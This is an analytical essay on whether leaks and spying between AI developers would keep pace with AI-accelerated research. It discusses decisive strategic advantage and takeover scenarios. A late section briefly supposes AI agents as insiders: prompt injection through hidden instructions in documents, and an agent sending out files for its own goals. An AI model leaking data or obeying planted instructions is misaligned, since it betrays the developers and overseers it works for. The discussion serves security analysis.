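# Would 10 to 100 Times Faster AI Research Bring More Leaks and Spying Between AI Projects?

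## The claim, and what a rate of leaks means

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish part of what they learn and keep the rest secret. Some of those secrets get out anyway, for example when an engineer changes jobs and talks, someone leaves a server open, or a foreign intelligence service breaks in. How often this happens affects how far one AI project can pull ahead of the others, and it would matter more if AI systems came to do much of the research. If research ran ten times faster while secrets kept getting out at today's pace, the leading project would make discoveries much faster than its rivals could learn of them. A lead of a few months could then include discoveries that now take years to make. If leaks and theft sped up along with the research, rivals would miss about the same share of the leader's discoveries as they do today.

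The question in this form comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2019 blog post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had said that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". People in the field call this scenario a soft takeoff, in which progress is very fast but continuous and spread over many projects. Some of them concluded that no single project could get far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that progress would be this fast but disputed the conclusion. He saw a chance of 30% or more that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it take over the world. As part of his argument, he claimed that the rate of leaks and successful spying would not rise 10 to 100 times along with the speed of research. He expected it to be "only a bit higher than it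 currently is", since people, their institutions and the internet would stay much the same. He also wrote that he did not "feel particularly confident" about this and would love to see someone explore it in depth.

Kokotajlo argued from military history that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the rest. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and at a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years (under four months) would. Whether a project can stay that far ahead depends partly on how long it can keep its secrets. He later withdrew the post's main argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. In a reply to a comment on the review, he said he still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology, but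 no longer knew whether this would be enough to keep a leader ahead.

### What can get out, and by which routes

The most obvious thing to steal is a finished model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without paying to train it. Because the weights are in a single file, a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch for anyone moving them.

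Know-how is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights are found in code on developers' hard drives, in documents and chat messages, and in the heads of researchers and executives. Many are compact enough to leak through one conversation or a glance at somebody's screen. They are also valuable. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. On that trend, a project that obtained two years' worth of insights it lacked could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. However,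 much of the historical gain came from openly published research, so the figure indicates how valuable insights are but gives little indication of how much of that value depends on secrecy.

The code, the training data and the plans fall between the weights and the insights. Code contains insights in a form that already runs. Training data may have taken years to collect and clean. A rival who sees the plans can learn which approaches the leader has dropped and which it is backing with its largest training runs, and knowing that something works lets the rival skip many experiments. The categories also overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, and that some insights could lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. Frequent leaks are therefore a hazard even if one's main worry is that a single project will end up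 with too much power.

Kokotajlo named three routes by which a project's discoveries reach others. In a leak, secret information gets out through the project's own people or systems, on purpose or by accident, without a rival working to obtain it. In successful spying, a rival project or a state obtains the information by its own effort, whether by recruiting an employee or breaking into a computer. An engineer who takes files to a new job has leaked them, but if the new employer hired the engineer to get the files, this is spying. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened.

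The third route is selling or using a technology in a way that makes it easy to copy. A company that lets the public put questions to its model also lets competitors train their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, copies part of the model's ability without access to the weights. Kokotajlo's claim about leaks and spies does not cover this route. He dealt with it separately, arguing that faster research would not put projects under 10 to 100 times more pressure to earn money quickly, so a leader with patient funders could decline to sell. The separation makes sense because a project controls whether it sells, unlike whether it is robbed. But the route makes little difference to a follower trying to catch up, so counting only leaks and thefts will understate how much the follower learns.

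### Four meanings of "rate"

The claim is that a rate would rise only a bit, and "rate" can mean at least four things here. An invented example helps distinguish them. A project makes 100 discoveries a year that are worth keeping secret. Ten times a year, somebody leaks or steals one of them, on average twelve months after the project made it.

The calendar leak rate, the number of leaks per calendar year, is ten. If 100 discoveries count as one unit of progress, there are also ten leaks per unit. Ten percent of discoveries leak, after a delay of twelve months.

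Now suppose research runs ten times faster and the number of leaks and thefts doubles. The project makes 1,000 discoveries a year and suffers 20 events, so the calendar leak rate has doubled. But the leak rate per unit of progress has fallen fivefold, from ten events per 100 discoveries to two. The project's security officer would correctly report the worst year on record, even though a rival that depended on stolen secrets would be learning a smaller share of what the leader knew than before.

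| | Today's pace | Ten times faster, single secrets escape | Ten times faster, one theft takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries per year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leaks and thefts per calendar year | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Leaks and thefts per 100 discoveries | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of discoveries that escape | 10% | 2% | 100% |
| Average delay before escape | 12 months | 12 months | about 6 months |
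| Discoveries the project makes during that delay | 100 | 1,000 | about 500 |

The fivefold fall follows from a general rule. If events per year multiply by *k* and research speeds up by a factor of *s*, events per unit of progress multiply by *k*/*s*. Kokotajlo's "only a bit higher" describes *k*, but the consequence he drew depends on *k*/*s*. Suppose AI tools tripled the number of successful intrusions per year. That would refute the claim as he worded it, yet their rate per unit of progress would still fall by 70% at a speedup of ten and by 97% at a speedup of a hundred. For the rate of leaks and thefts per unit of progress to hold steady, their yearly number would have to multiply by the full 10 or 100. Evidence that AI makes spying somewhat easier therefore weakens his argument less than it first appears to.

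The table's last column supports the opposite conclusion. It has the same 20 events as the column beside it, but one of them, on the last day of the year, is a complete copy of the project's files. The rival therefore gets all of the discoveries, half a year old on average, instead of 2% of them. A count of incidents gives an overheard remark the same weight as a stolen code base, so a low leak rate per unit of progress protects a leader only if the typical haul stays small. Such counts also omit thefts that nobody noticed.

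Delay matters more after a speedup because the leader makes more discoveries in the same time. In the middle column, escaped secrets are a year old, just as they are at today's pace, but in that year the leader has made 1,000 further discoveries instead of 100. By Kokotajlo's thresholds, a lead of 0.3 years is enough for a decisive strategic advantage at the hundredfold end of his range. A rival that made no discoveries of its own, but once a year stole everything the leader had and could use it the same day, would draw level at each theft but be more than 0.3 years behind for about 70% of the year. Real followers do their own research, which narrows the gap, and need time to use what they steal, which widens it.

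### How fast AI research is speeding up now

A speedup of ten means that AI research makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten years at today's pace. Nobody has observed a speedup close to that. The best measurements so far of AI-driven acceleration come from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they show a speedup of about two.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, stated that the company's own measurements showed no lasting doubling in the speed of development attributable to AI. Six weeks later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's staff and unpublished data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic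 was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the measurement behind this. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace roughly doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.8 times.

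This contradicts the September system card less than it seems to. METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released, which, according to Infobae, is METR's reason for its figure being higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Small differences attract a lot of attention because Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at two. According to Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting the threshold requires that progress run, or be about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"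 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had done so.

The figure is uncertain. METR says that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is within Kokotajlo's range, but METR treated it as very weak evidence. The respondents put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

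A tenfold pace is a little over three doublings from METR's baseline, and Anthropic has made about one of them. If the tenfold increase is measured from today's pace, all of those doublings remain. Some observers expect the company to make them quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, perhaps less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months but said it had no confidence in that finding. One year's change in slope at one developer is weak evidence for extrapolating to a tenfold pace, and weaker still for a hundredfold pace.

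Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. A method for accelerating research is itself an algorithmic insight, and a rival that obtained it would also speed up its own research.

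Anthropic has since given up some speed for security. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself and announced voluntary steps in the same direction. One step is to move the start of the next model's main training run from November to January 2027, partly to protect the weights better, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The speedup and the number of leaks are therefore not independent, because a developer that fears theft can choose to go slower.

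## The argument that leaks would not keep pace

Kokotajlo built a small model in which a project can pull ahead of every rival while making only a small share of the world's discoveries. He built it to show why a common answer to worries about a single dominant project fails. People who expected a soft takeoff often argued that one project would have to out-innovate everyone else combined to take over the world, and that no company or country comes close to doing that.

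Each project in the model makes discoveries at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard each one. Published discoveries help every project equally, and each project can also use its own hoard, so one project leads another only by having a larger hoard. The other projects may together hold many more secrets than the leader does, but they cannot use one another's.

Suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year and each of the other nine makes 10. Together the nine make 90 discoveries a year, but the leader's advantage over each of them still grows by two a year. Kokotajlo added that discoveries also help a project make further discoveries, which would widen the gap faster and faster.

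Leaks and spying can stop the gap between the leader and its rivals from growing. Suppose the leader makes two more secret discoveries a year than each rival. If each rival obtains two of the leader's secrets a year and the leader gets none back, the gap stays the same. When research runs ten times faster, the leader makes 20 more secret discoveries a year than each rival. If leaks and thefts also increase tenfold, each rival obtains 20 secrets a year and the gap still does not grow. If they only double, each rival obtains four and the gap grows by 16 discoveries a year. Kokotajlo therefore needed a claim about the rate of leaks and spying.

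Kokotajlo assumed that some secrets would get out. In his sketch, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on, backed by huge investments or government money. They keep using public research but hoard their own. The leader starts one year ahead of the second-placed project, and spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months midway through. Kokotajlo thought six months might still be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, because by then it would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But by his own multiplier of 10 to 100, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. He considered a lead of thirty years decisive. A six-month lead would match that only at a speedup of 60 or more, while the original one-year lead would match it at 30. So at speedups between 30 and 60, the losses in his sketch would take away the leader's decisive strategic advantage.

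### Why the rate might stay near today's

Besides the continuity of people, institutions and the internet, Kokotajlo considered new AI tools, which might make leaking and spying easier or harder.

Continuity matters because a faster laboratory does not make an engineer grow resentful sooner or help a recruiter win the engineer's trust sooner. To the extent that leaks depend on these human bottlenecks, there is little reason to expect ten times as many per year. The point about AI tools is weaker. Uncertainty about whether the tools will favour thieves or guards is not evidence that the two effects will cancel out. Leaks could still rise or fall by a large amount, so the point cannot support a forecast as narrow as "only a bit higher".

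Kokotajlo also pointed to two historical cases. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country. The British case seems to count against his argument, but he answered that "entire economies are a lot more leaky than AI projects". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he added that spies had decades to work in during the Industrial Revolution, while spies in a soft takeoff would have a few years or even months.

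This point about time is separate from the claim that the yearly rate would stay low, and it may be the better argument. Suppose serious leaks happen to a project at random, once a year on average. The project has about a 5% chance of going three years without one, but about a 74% chance of going 0.3 years. If leaks come twice as often, the chances fall to about 0.25% and 55%. Kokotajlo wrote that a project could go "3 years to 0.3 years without a leak", and the short end of that range is much more plausible than the long end, at least at this assumed rate. If leaks sped up as much as research, either period would carry the same risk as thirty years at today's rate, and the chance of avoiding a leak would be practically zero.

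### A strong version and a weak one

In the comments under the post, Kokotajlo defended a more modest claim than the one he had originally made. He agreed with Christiano that spying technology would speed up at least as much as AI technology in general. But he expected successful spying to grow by less than 10 to 100 times, because human spies have to climb through the ranks of the organisation they are spying on, which technology does little to speed up, and because the technology for catching spies would also improve.

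The forecast that leaks would be "only a bit higher" is much stronger than the forecast that they would be "less than 10 to 100 times higher". Five times as many successful operations per year would refute the strong forecast but not the weak one. The weak forecast is therefore easier to defend, but the leader may gain less if only that one is true. In the example with ten projects, a ninefold rise in leaks at a tenfold speedup would fit the weak forecast, yet the gap would widen by only two discoveries a year instead of 16. That is no faster than it would widen at today's pace with no leaks.

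If every spying operation needs both good software and an insider, the shortage of insiders limits the number of leaks however good the software becomes. But many break-ins over the internet need no insider. Suppose a project loses five secrets a year to computer intrusion and five to human spies. If AI makes intrusion ten times as productive and leaves human spying unchanged, the yearly total rises from 10 to 55. At a hundredfold increase, it rises to 505. The strong version of the argument is then badly wrong. The weak version remains true, but leaks per unit of progress fall only by about half. For them to fall much further, defences against intrusion must improve too. If most thefts are intrusions, the argument depends mainly on how much defenders improve and hardly at all on human spying staying slow.

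Incentives are another problem for the strong version. Kokotajlo himself expected spying to become more rewarding than at any time in history, and governments that see larger rewards will presumably assign more officers and money to it. This could easily multiply the number of attempts several times. It is less of a problem for the weak version, because new recruits still need time to reach a useful position. A spy who needs three years to get access to the important files would be no use in a race that lasts 0.3 years, so a government would have to rely on people it had already placed.

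However, those people could pass on more as research sped up. For example, a spy might copy a leading laboratory's internal research reports every month. If the laboratory starts working ten times faster, each month's reports contain ten times as many discoveries, and the spy passes them all on without any extra risk. Both versions of the claim hold because the number of thefts has not changed, but the rival still receives the same share of the laboratory's discoveries as before.

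### The exchange with Christiano

In the comments, Christiano wrote mostly about trade. In his view, real projects make heavy use of one another's private discoveries by paying for them. He argued that a project that refuses to sell earns less, so it can buy less computing power and less access to other people's technology. He expected projects that traded to be much faster than those that kept their discoveries in-house, and he doubted that investors could make up the difference once AI was driving the whole economy. Kokotajlo replied that this was true only in the long run, since AI projects had already run for years on money from investors and parent companies.

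Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a company could avoid the dilemma by selling the use of its AI without handing over the means of building it, much as Google sells access to its search engine while keeping the algorithms secret. Kokotajlo accepted this. The suggestion helps his argument about money, but selling access leaves the leader open to distillation.

They also disagreed about where progress comes from. Kokotajlo thought that AI research depended on rare, talented people talking face to face. Christiano thought that most progress came from computing power, energy, data and other software, and that these would matter even more as AI became a larger part of the economy. If Christiano is right, leaks matter less to the outcome, whether or not they become more frequent, because a project can't get a data centre by spying. Kokotajlo noted that one project might then pull ahead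 by having more computing power than any other. Christiano answered that to have more than all the others combined, a project would already need to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

Spying came up when they discussed whether the followers could unite. Kokotajlo argued that a coalition would have to keep its research from the leader, since otherwise the leader would use it for free. Christiano asked whether this meant that the leader could spy on everyone else while nobody could spy on the leader. He said that companies today do not usually find the extra protection from spying worth giving up trade. He found it odd to expect AI to change this, because Kokotajlo himself expected spying to speed up less than research, which Christiano thought would make it matter less than it does now. Kokotajlo thought spying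 would matter more because it had not sped up as much.

Christiano and Kokotajlo were measuring importance differently. Suppose a project makes 100 discoveries a year and steals 10 more. After a tenfold speedup, it makes 1,000 and, with twice as many successful thefts, steals 20. Stolen discoveries fall from about 9% of what it learns to 2%, as Christiano's reasoning predicts. But its rivals now have ten times as many secrets, so an operation that reached all of them would be worth far more, which is Kokotajlo's point. For a company deciding whether to hide its research, the measure that matters depends on how much a typical theft takes. If thieves get secrets one at a time, hiding protects only a small fraction of the company's research and is hardly worth the lost trade, but if a single break-in can take everything, the case for hiding grows stronger as research speeds up.

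Kokotajlo answered the question of who could spy on whom by arguing that the leader could keep secrets more easily than everyone else. A large fraction of the world contains many people and groups, he argued, and some of them will leak or sell secrets to the leader unless everyone adopts extraordinary security measures. He thought one corporation could, with difficulty, keep its secrets from the rest of the economy, but he did not see how the rest of the economy could keep secrets from one powerful corporation.

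Simple arithmetic partly supports him. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, a secret that 20 people know has an 18% chance of leaking that year, and one that 1,000 people know is almost certain to leak. But this applies only to what the members of a coalition share widely. A discovery that one member keeps to a small team is about as safe as the leader's own. The coalition therefore has to choose between pooling its research, which makes leaks more likely, and keeping it separate, which gives up much of the benefit of a coalition. Kokotajlo expected this to push any serious coalition towards putting a few people in control, which would make it resemble one more large project.

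In the exchange, Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. But he did not think a company could do the same.

### The mistake about leads

None of the commenters had spotted what Kokotajlo came to see as his main error. He explained it in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which restated his argument in an improved form. He argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, that leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, and that a project that had one at the start of a soft takeoff might well keep it for a few years. To support the last step, he listed lost sales and spying or leaks as things that could shorten a lead, and things that could lengthen it, such as the hoarded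 discoveries themselves and the talent and investment that a known leader attracts. The list suggested that leads would grow, but it left out something that shortens every lead measured in time.

One can measure a project's lead in ideas or in clock time. A project with 100 hoarded ideas is 90 ideas ahead of a project with 10, and it is three years ahead if the second project needs three years to reach what the first has now. At a constant pace the two measures rise and fall together, but when everybody speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead requires ten times as many ideas as before. Kokotajlo showed that the leader's hoard would grow and assumed that its lead in years would therefore not shrink.

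He illustrated this with two identical cars on the ramp to a motorway. Both are moving at 3 metres per second, and the first is 9 metres ahead, a lead of three seconds. Each then accelerates to 30 metres per second using its own engine, with the second car doing everything three seconds after the first. Once both reach that speed, the lead has grown to 90 metres but is still three seconds. The equivalent in research is a world in which all projects hoard everything, so each gets faster only through its own discoveries.

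Now suppose that all the acceleration comes from a strong wind, which stands for published research and pushes both cars at the same moment. They are still 9 metres apart when they reach 30 metres per second, but the second car now covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. Kokotajlo's example was a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries in-house and gets 90% from public sources. If the engines likewise provide a tenth of the acceleration and the wind provides the rest, the cars end up about 17 metres, or 0.57 seconds, apart, so the lead has grown in metres but shrunk by four fifths in seconds.

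The same calculation works for years of research. If a share *h* of the leader's progress stays secret and research runs *s* times faster, the part of a three-year lead that rests on published work is divided by *s*, while the rest keeps its full length. The lead becomes 3 × (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) years. This assumes that the two projects are equally capable and that the follower makes the leader's secret discoveries for itself three years later.

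| Share of the leader's progress that stays secret | Three-year lead after a tenfold speedup | Three-year lead after a hundredfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 1.1 years | 0.92 years |
| 10% | 0.57 years | 0.33 years |
| 8% | 0.52 years | 0.27 years |
| 0% | 0.3 years | 0.03 years |
| *Lead needed, by Kokotajlo's estimate* | *3 years* | *0.3 years* |

With this correction, a leader at a tenfold speedup would keep the three-year lead it needs only if it relied on no published research at all. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. In the comments on the review, he wrote that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". This automatic shrinking of a project's lead is stronger when progress is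 spread more widely among projects.

At a hundredfold speedup, however, the required lead also shrinks, and the original argument holds up better than his retraction suggests. A leader with a 10% secret share is just above the threshold. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a corporation a decisive strategic advantage. The formula gives the same result at a hundredfold speedup, where a 30% share would make even a one-year lead just sufficient, but the opposite result at a tenfold speedup. The thresholds are rough guesses from military history, so a narrow pass or fail in the table is weak evidence.

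In this calculation, leaks reduce the leader's secret share, because a discovery that escapes to everyone as soon as the leader makes it no longer counts towards that share. If a fifth of the leader's in-house discoveries escape this way, a secret share of 10% becomes 8%, and at a hundredfold speedup the lead drops from just above the threshold to just below it. Such leaks do less harm to a leader that does most of its own research. But if the leader makes only a few percent of the discoveries it uses, even perfect secrecy will not preserve its three-year lead.

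### What Kokotajlo still believed

Kokotajlo kept the claim about leaks and spies after the retraction. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that some kinds of progress might be harder to speed up than others. Much of what makes leaking and spying possible is social, so it could lag behind AI technology, which would make it easier for a project to hoard more and more ideas. Kokotajlo agreed and said this was roughly what he had meant in 2019. He had doubts about whether this effect could outweigh the automatic shrinking, but he was comfortable predicting that a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely this time than during earlier accelerations.

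Another commenter asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than its lead in years. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". His thresholds already imply something similar, since both equal thirty years of discoveries at the old pace. A project that starts three years ahead therefore has to multiply its lead in ideas by ten, and whether it can depends on the share of its discoveries that rivals obtain.

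In 2025 he repeated that people leak and spy at a human pace, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an article from the research organisation Forethought. But he conceded that copying might speed up almost as much as research if both sides had similarly capable AI.

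## Whether copying would speed up as much as research

To benefit from stealing a secret, a rival has to find out who or what holds it, get access, take the material, understand it and use it. AI could make some of these steps much faster and leave others about as slow as they are now.

| Step | What takes time today | How much AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Working out which person or machine holds the secret | A lot, since most of the work is searching and sorting |
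| Getting access | Recruiting someone, placing a spy or finding a way into a network | A lot for networks, little for people |
| Taking the material | Minutes for a conversation, longer for a large file that guards are watching | Little, but the step is usually short |
| Understanding it | Engineers reading code and repeating experiments | Disputed |
| Putting it to use | Obtaining chips and power, training new models | Partly, since construction and manufacturing also take time |

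People limit how fast spying can go mainly when a spy has to get access through another person. Suppose an operation takes 24 months today: two to find a target, twelve to get access, one to take the material, five to understand it and four to put it to use. If AI makes everything except access ten times faster, the operation still takes 13.2 months. If the spy breaks in over a network instead, and AI makes getting access ten times faster too, the operation takes 2.4 months. A spy will tend to choose the quickest route the defender has left open, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of attacking a developer's algorithmic insights.

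Slow access also matters less than the example suggests, because a spy already in place does not have to gain access again. The thief still has to understand each new batch of stolen material and put it to use. In an operation that runs for years, the time this takes determines how far behind the leader the thief remains.

### Learning to use stolen code

One commenter on Kokotajlo's 2019 post thought that the absorption time, the time between obtaining a secret and being able to use it, might be too long for theft to help. During the Industrial Revolution, thirty years gave people plenty of time to understand and copy leaked knowledge. But the commenter argued that a slower AI team that obtained the leader's source code might not learn to use it as skilfully as the leader within 3 years, let alone 0.3 years.

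Another reader guessed that learning how stolen code works would speed up along with innovation in general. Automated tests would help a team pick up the basics, and software could do much of the fine-tuning without anyone knowing the code well. But the reader said this might not hold if AI tools can generate large numbers of designs for new models, because progress may then depend on engineers who have developed an intuition for which designs work. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that this intuition was the bottleneck.

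Stolen code does not come with the intuition of the people who wrote it. However, if AI systems do most of the leader's research, much of that intuition will be in their weights, which a thief can copy. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, gives a project separate security ratings for its weights and its algorithmic secrets. A thief with enough computing power can run a stolen model almost at once without understanding how it works, but needs time to study a stolen training method and fit it into its own systems.

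A lack of computing power can slow a project that steals research, even if it understands what it stole. Another commenter in 2019 compared AI with battleships, saying that a better design gave no country a large advantage for long because every country with the infrastructure to build the new type switched to it. The commenter expected AI technology to spread quickly in the same way, but thought that very fast growth might open gaps in infrastructure that a few leaked algorithms could not close. For example, a project that obtained all of the leader's methods but had a tenth of its chips could still do only a tenth as much training.

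### Inventing and copying from clues

Kokotajlo returned to the subject six years later, in a debate about whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce most of the world's output. Davidson (2025) had raised that question in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* The objection he took most seriously was that other countries could hack, spy, take products apart or read announcements to copy the leader's technology, without doing the hard work of discovery. His example was o1, a model that OpenAI designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a graph relating the model's performance to the computing power it used while answering, and Davidson says the announcement made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

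In the comments, Kokotajlo objected that copying would stay slow. When a foreign company starts selling a new product, engineers elsewhere need time to take it apart, work out how the company made it and reproduce the ideas in their own factories. He expected this delay to stay about the same even if the leader's research ran a hundred times faster, so the copying "might as well not be happening".

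Davidson argued that if AI can design new technology a hundred times faster, it should also be able to copy technology a hundred times faster, since a copier does the same kind of work with extra clues to start from. He also expected a faster economy to move goods and adopt products faster, which would give foreign copiers those clues sooner.

Some historical evidence suggests that clues help rivals catch up. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a dispute in the United States in the late 1940s over how much the Smyth Report, the government's published account of its atomic bomb programme, had helped other countries. General Leslie Groves, who had run the programme, cared most about the technical secrets. His critics thought that knowing the general outline would save a rival a lot of time. The historian Michael Gordin judged the critics "more right than wrong", although Soviet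 spies were supplying further information that neither side knew about. If an outline is enough to save years, a rival can start copying as soon as the leader announces a result, and may not need to steal anything if it has good AI of its own.

The disagreement narrowed once Kokotajlo realised that he and Davidson had been imagining different scenarios. Kokotajlo had pictured superintelligent AI in one country and human engineers everywhere else, while Davidson had pictured similarly capable AI on both sides. Kokotajlo conceded the point for Davidson's scenario but did not think that scenario was relevant, because he expected one country to be well ahead of the rest.

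Davidson then proposed a case in between, in which the United States develops superintelligence first, China is six months behind and European companies can use AI from both. Kokotajlo estimated that German engineers without AI would copy products at today's pace, taking months, if not years. With Chinese AI they would be faster, but slower than the hundredfold pace of the American research. To judge how much slower, he used the AI research in his scenario as a comparison. When the leader's algorithms in that scenario are improving a hundred times faster than normal, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that can match the best human researchers. He admitted that copying products differs from AI research, but thought the comparison might be good enough.

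Davidson's own estimate was that, at the scenario's pace of progress, six months would correspond to about a millionfold difference in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He thought this might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He conceded that Germany might well be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI. But both estimates rest on the pace of progress in the scenario, which Kokotajlo himself called an "extremely unconfident best guess".

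Copiers could still get better AI in other ways. Davidson said German companies might rent American AI. If several American companies were competing to sell access, some would probably let customers use it to copy other American companies' products. A single American company that developed the products itself would have a strong reason to refuse. Davidson also expected the rapid improvement in AI software to end eventually, after which Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still had many years of expansion ahead, Germany could use that time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected software improvement and industrial expansion to overlap, so that the leader would be far ahead in factories and robots by the time the others had good enough AI.

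The claim that copiers will have much worse AI fits a race with one clear leader better than a soft takeoff, where many projects advance together. If the second-placed project is only a few weeks behind, it can use AI nearly as good as the leader's to copy anything it steals or observes. Its copying then speeds up almost as much as the leader's research, which helps it stay close. A project that is far behind has weaker AI, so it copies more slowly and falls further back. A small difference at the start could therefore decide whether a follower keeps up or drops out. If a project that had fallen far behind stole the weights of the leader's best model and had the chips to run it, it could rejoin the race, because it would then have comparable AI for copying everything else.

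### Fewer people with secrets, more machines with access

The rate of successful theft may change too. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo predicted that leaks and spying would "go way down" in a country substantially ahead of the others in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He reasoned that humans would no longer hold the important secrets, so rivals would have nobody to recruit and no job in which to place a spy. He thought stopping all the AI systems from leaking would not be hard, unlike stopping an entire industry of people, and he was fairly confident that the leader would also become much harder to hack.

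Davidson agreed that spying would fall sharply once AI replaced the human staff, and that hacking would decline too. But he suspected that spies and hackers do only a small part of the spreading of technology. He thought that what OpenAI sold and published mattered more in the case of o1, though he said spies might be unusually important in AI.

Kokotajlo's 2019 forecast depended on people staying much the same, while his later argument depends on projects no longer having employees who know their secrets. Both could be right at different stages. At a tenfold speedup, a project might still have hundreds of such employees, and the later argument applies in full only when it has none.

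As AI agents replace researchers, leaks may become rarer without rivals learning less. Suppose a project cuts its research staff from 1,000 to 100, and each remaining researcher supervises AI agents doing the work of ten people. If each person is as likely to leak as before, the project will have a tenth as many leaks. But each person who leaks may know ten times as much, so the total amount leaked could be unchanged.

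The agents also need access to the code and experiments to do their work. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access, and notes that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". By this broader definition, a fully automated project has no human insiders but may have many thousands of artificial ones. An outsider might trick an agent into handing over files, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads, or an agent might send files out to pursue a goal of its own.

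A developer has advantages in guarding against such leaks. It can record everything an agent reads and writes, and test the model thousands of times before giving it access, which no employer could do with its staff. Agents also do not take jobs with competitors. According to RUSI, some methods for managing human insiders also work for AI.

Copies of one model share the same weaknesses. If 1,000 employees each have a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the project can expect about ten leaks a year, most of them limited to what one person knows. If 10,000 copies of one model do the work instead, and a rival has a 10% chance each year of finding a trick that works on all of them, the expected number of incidents falls to one every ten years, but that one incident could expose everything.

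### How far behind a thief would be

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the frequency of thefts and the absorption time combine. A rival steals from the leader *L* times a year, at random moments, and takes everything the leader knows each time. The rival needs *A* years to absorb each theft and discovers nothing itself. The knowledge it can use is then on average 1/*L* + *A* years old.

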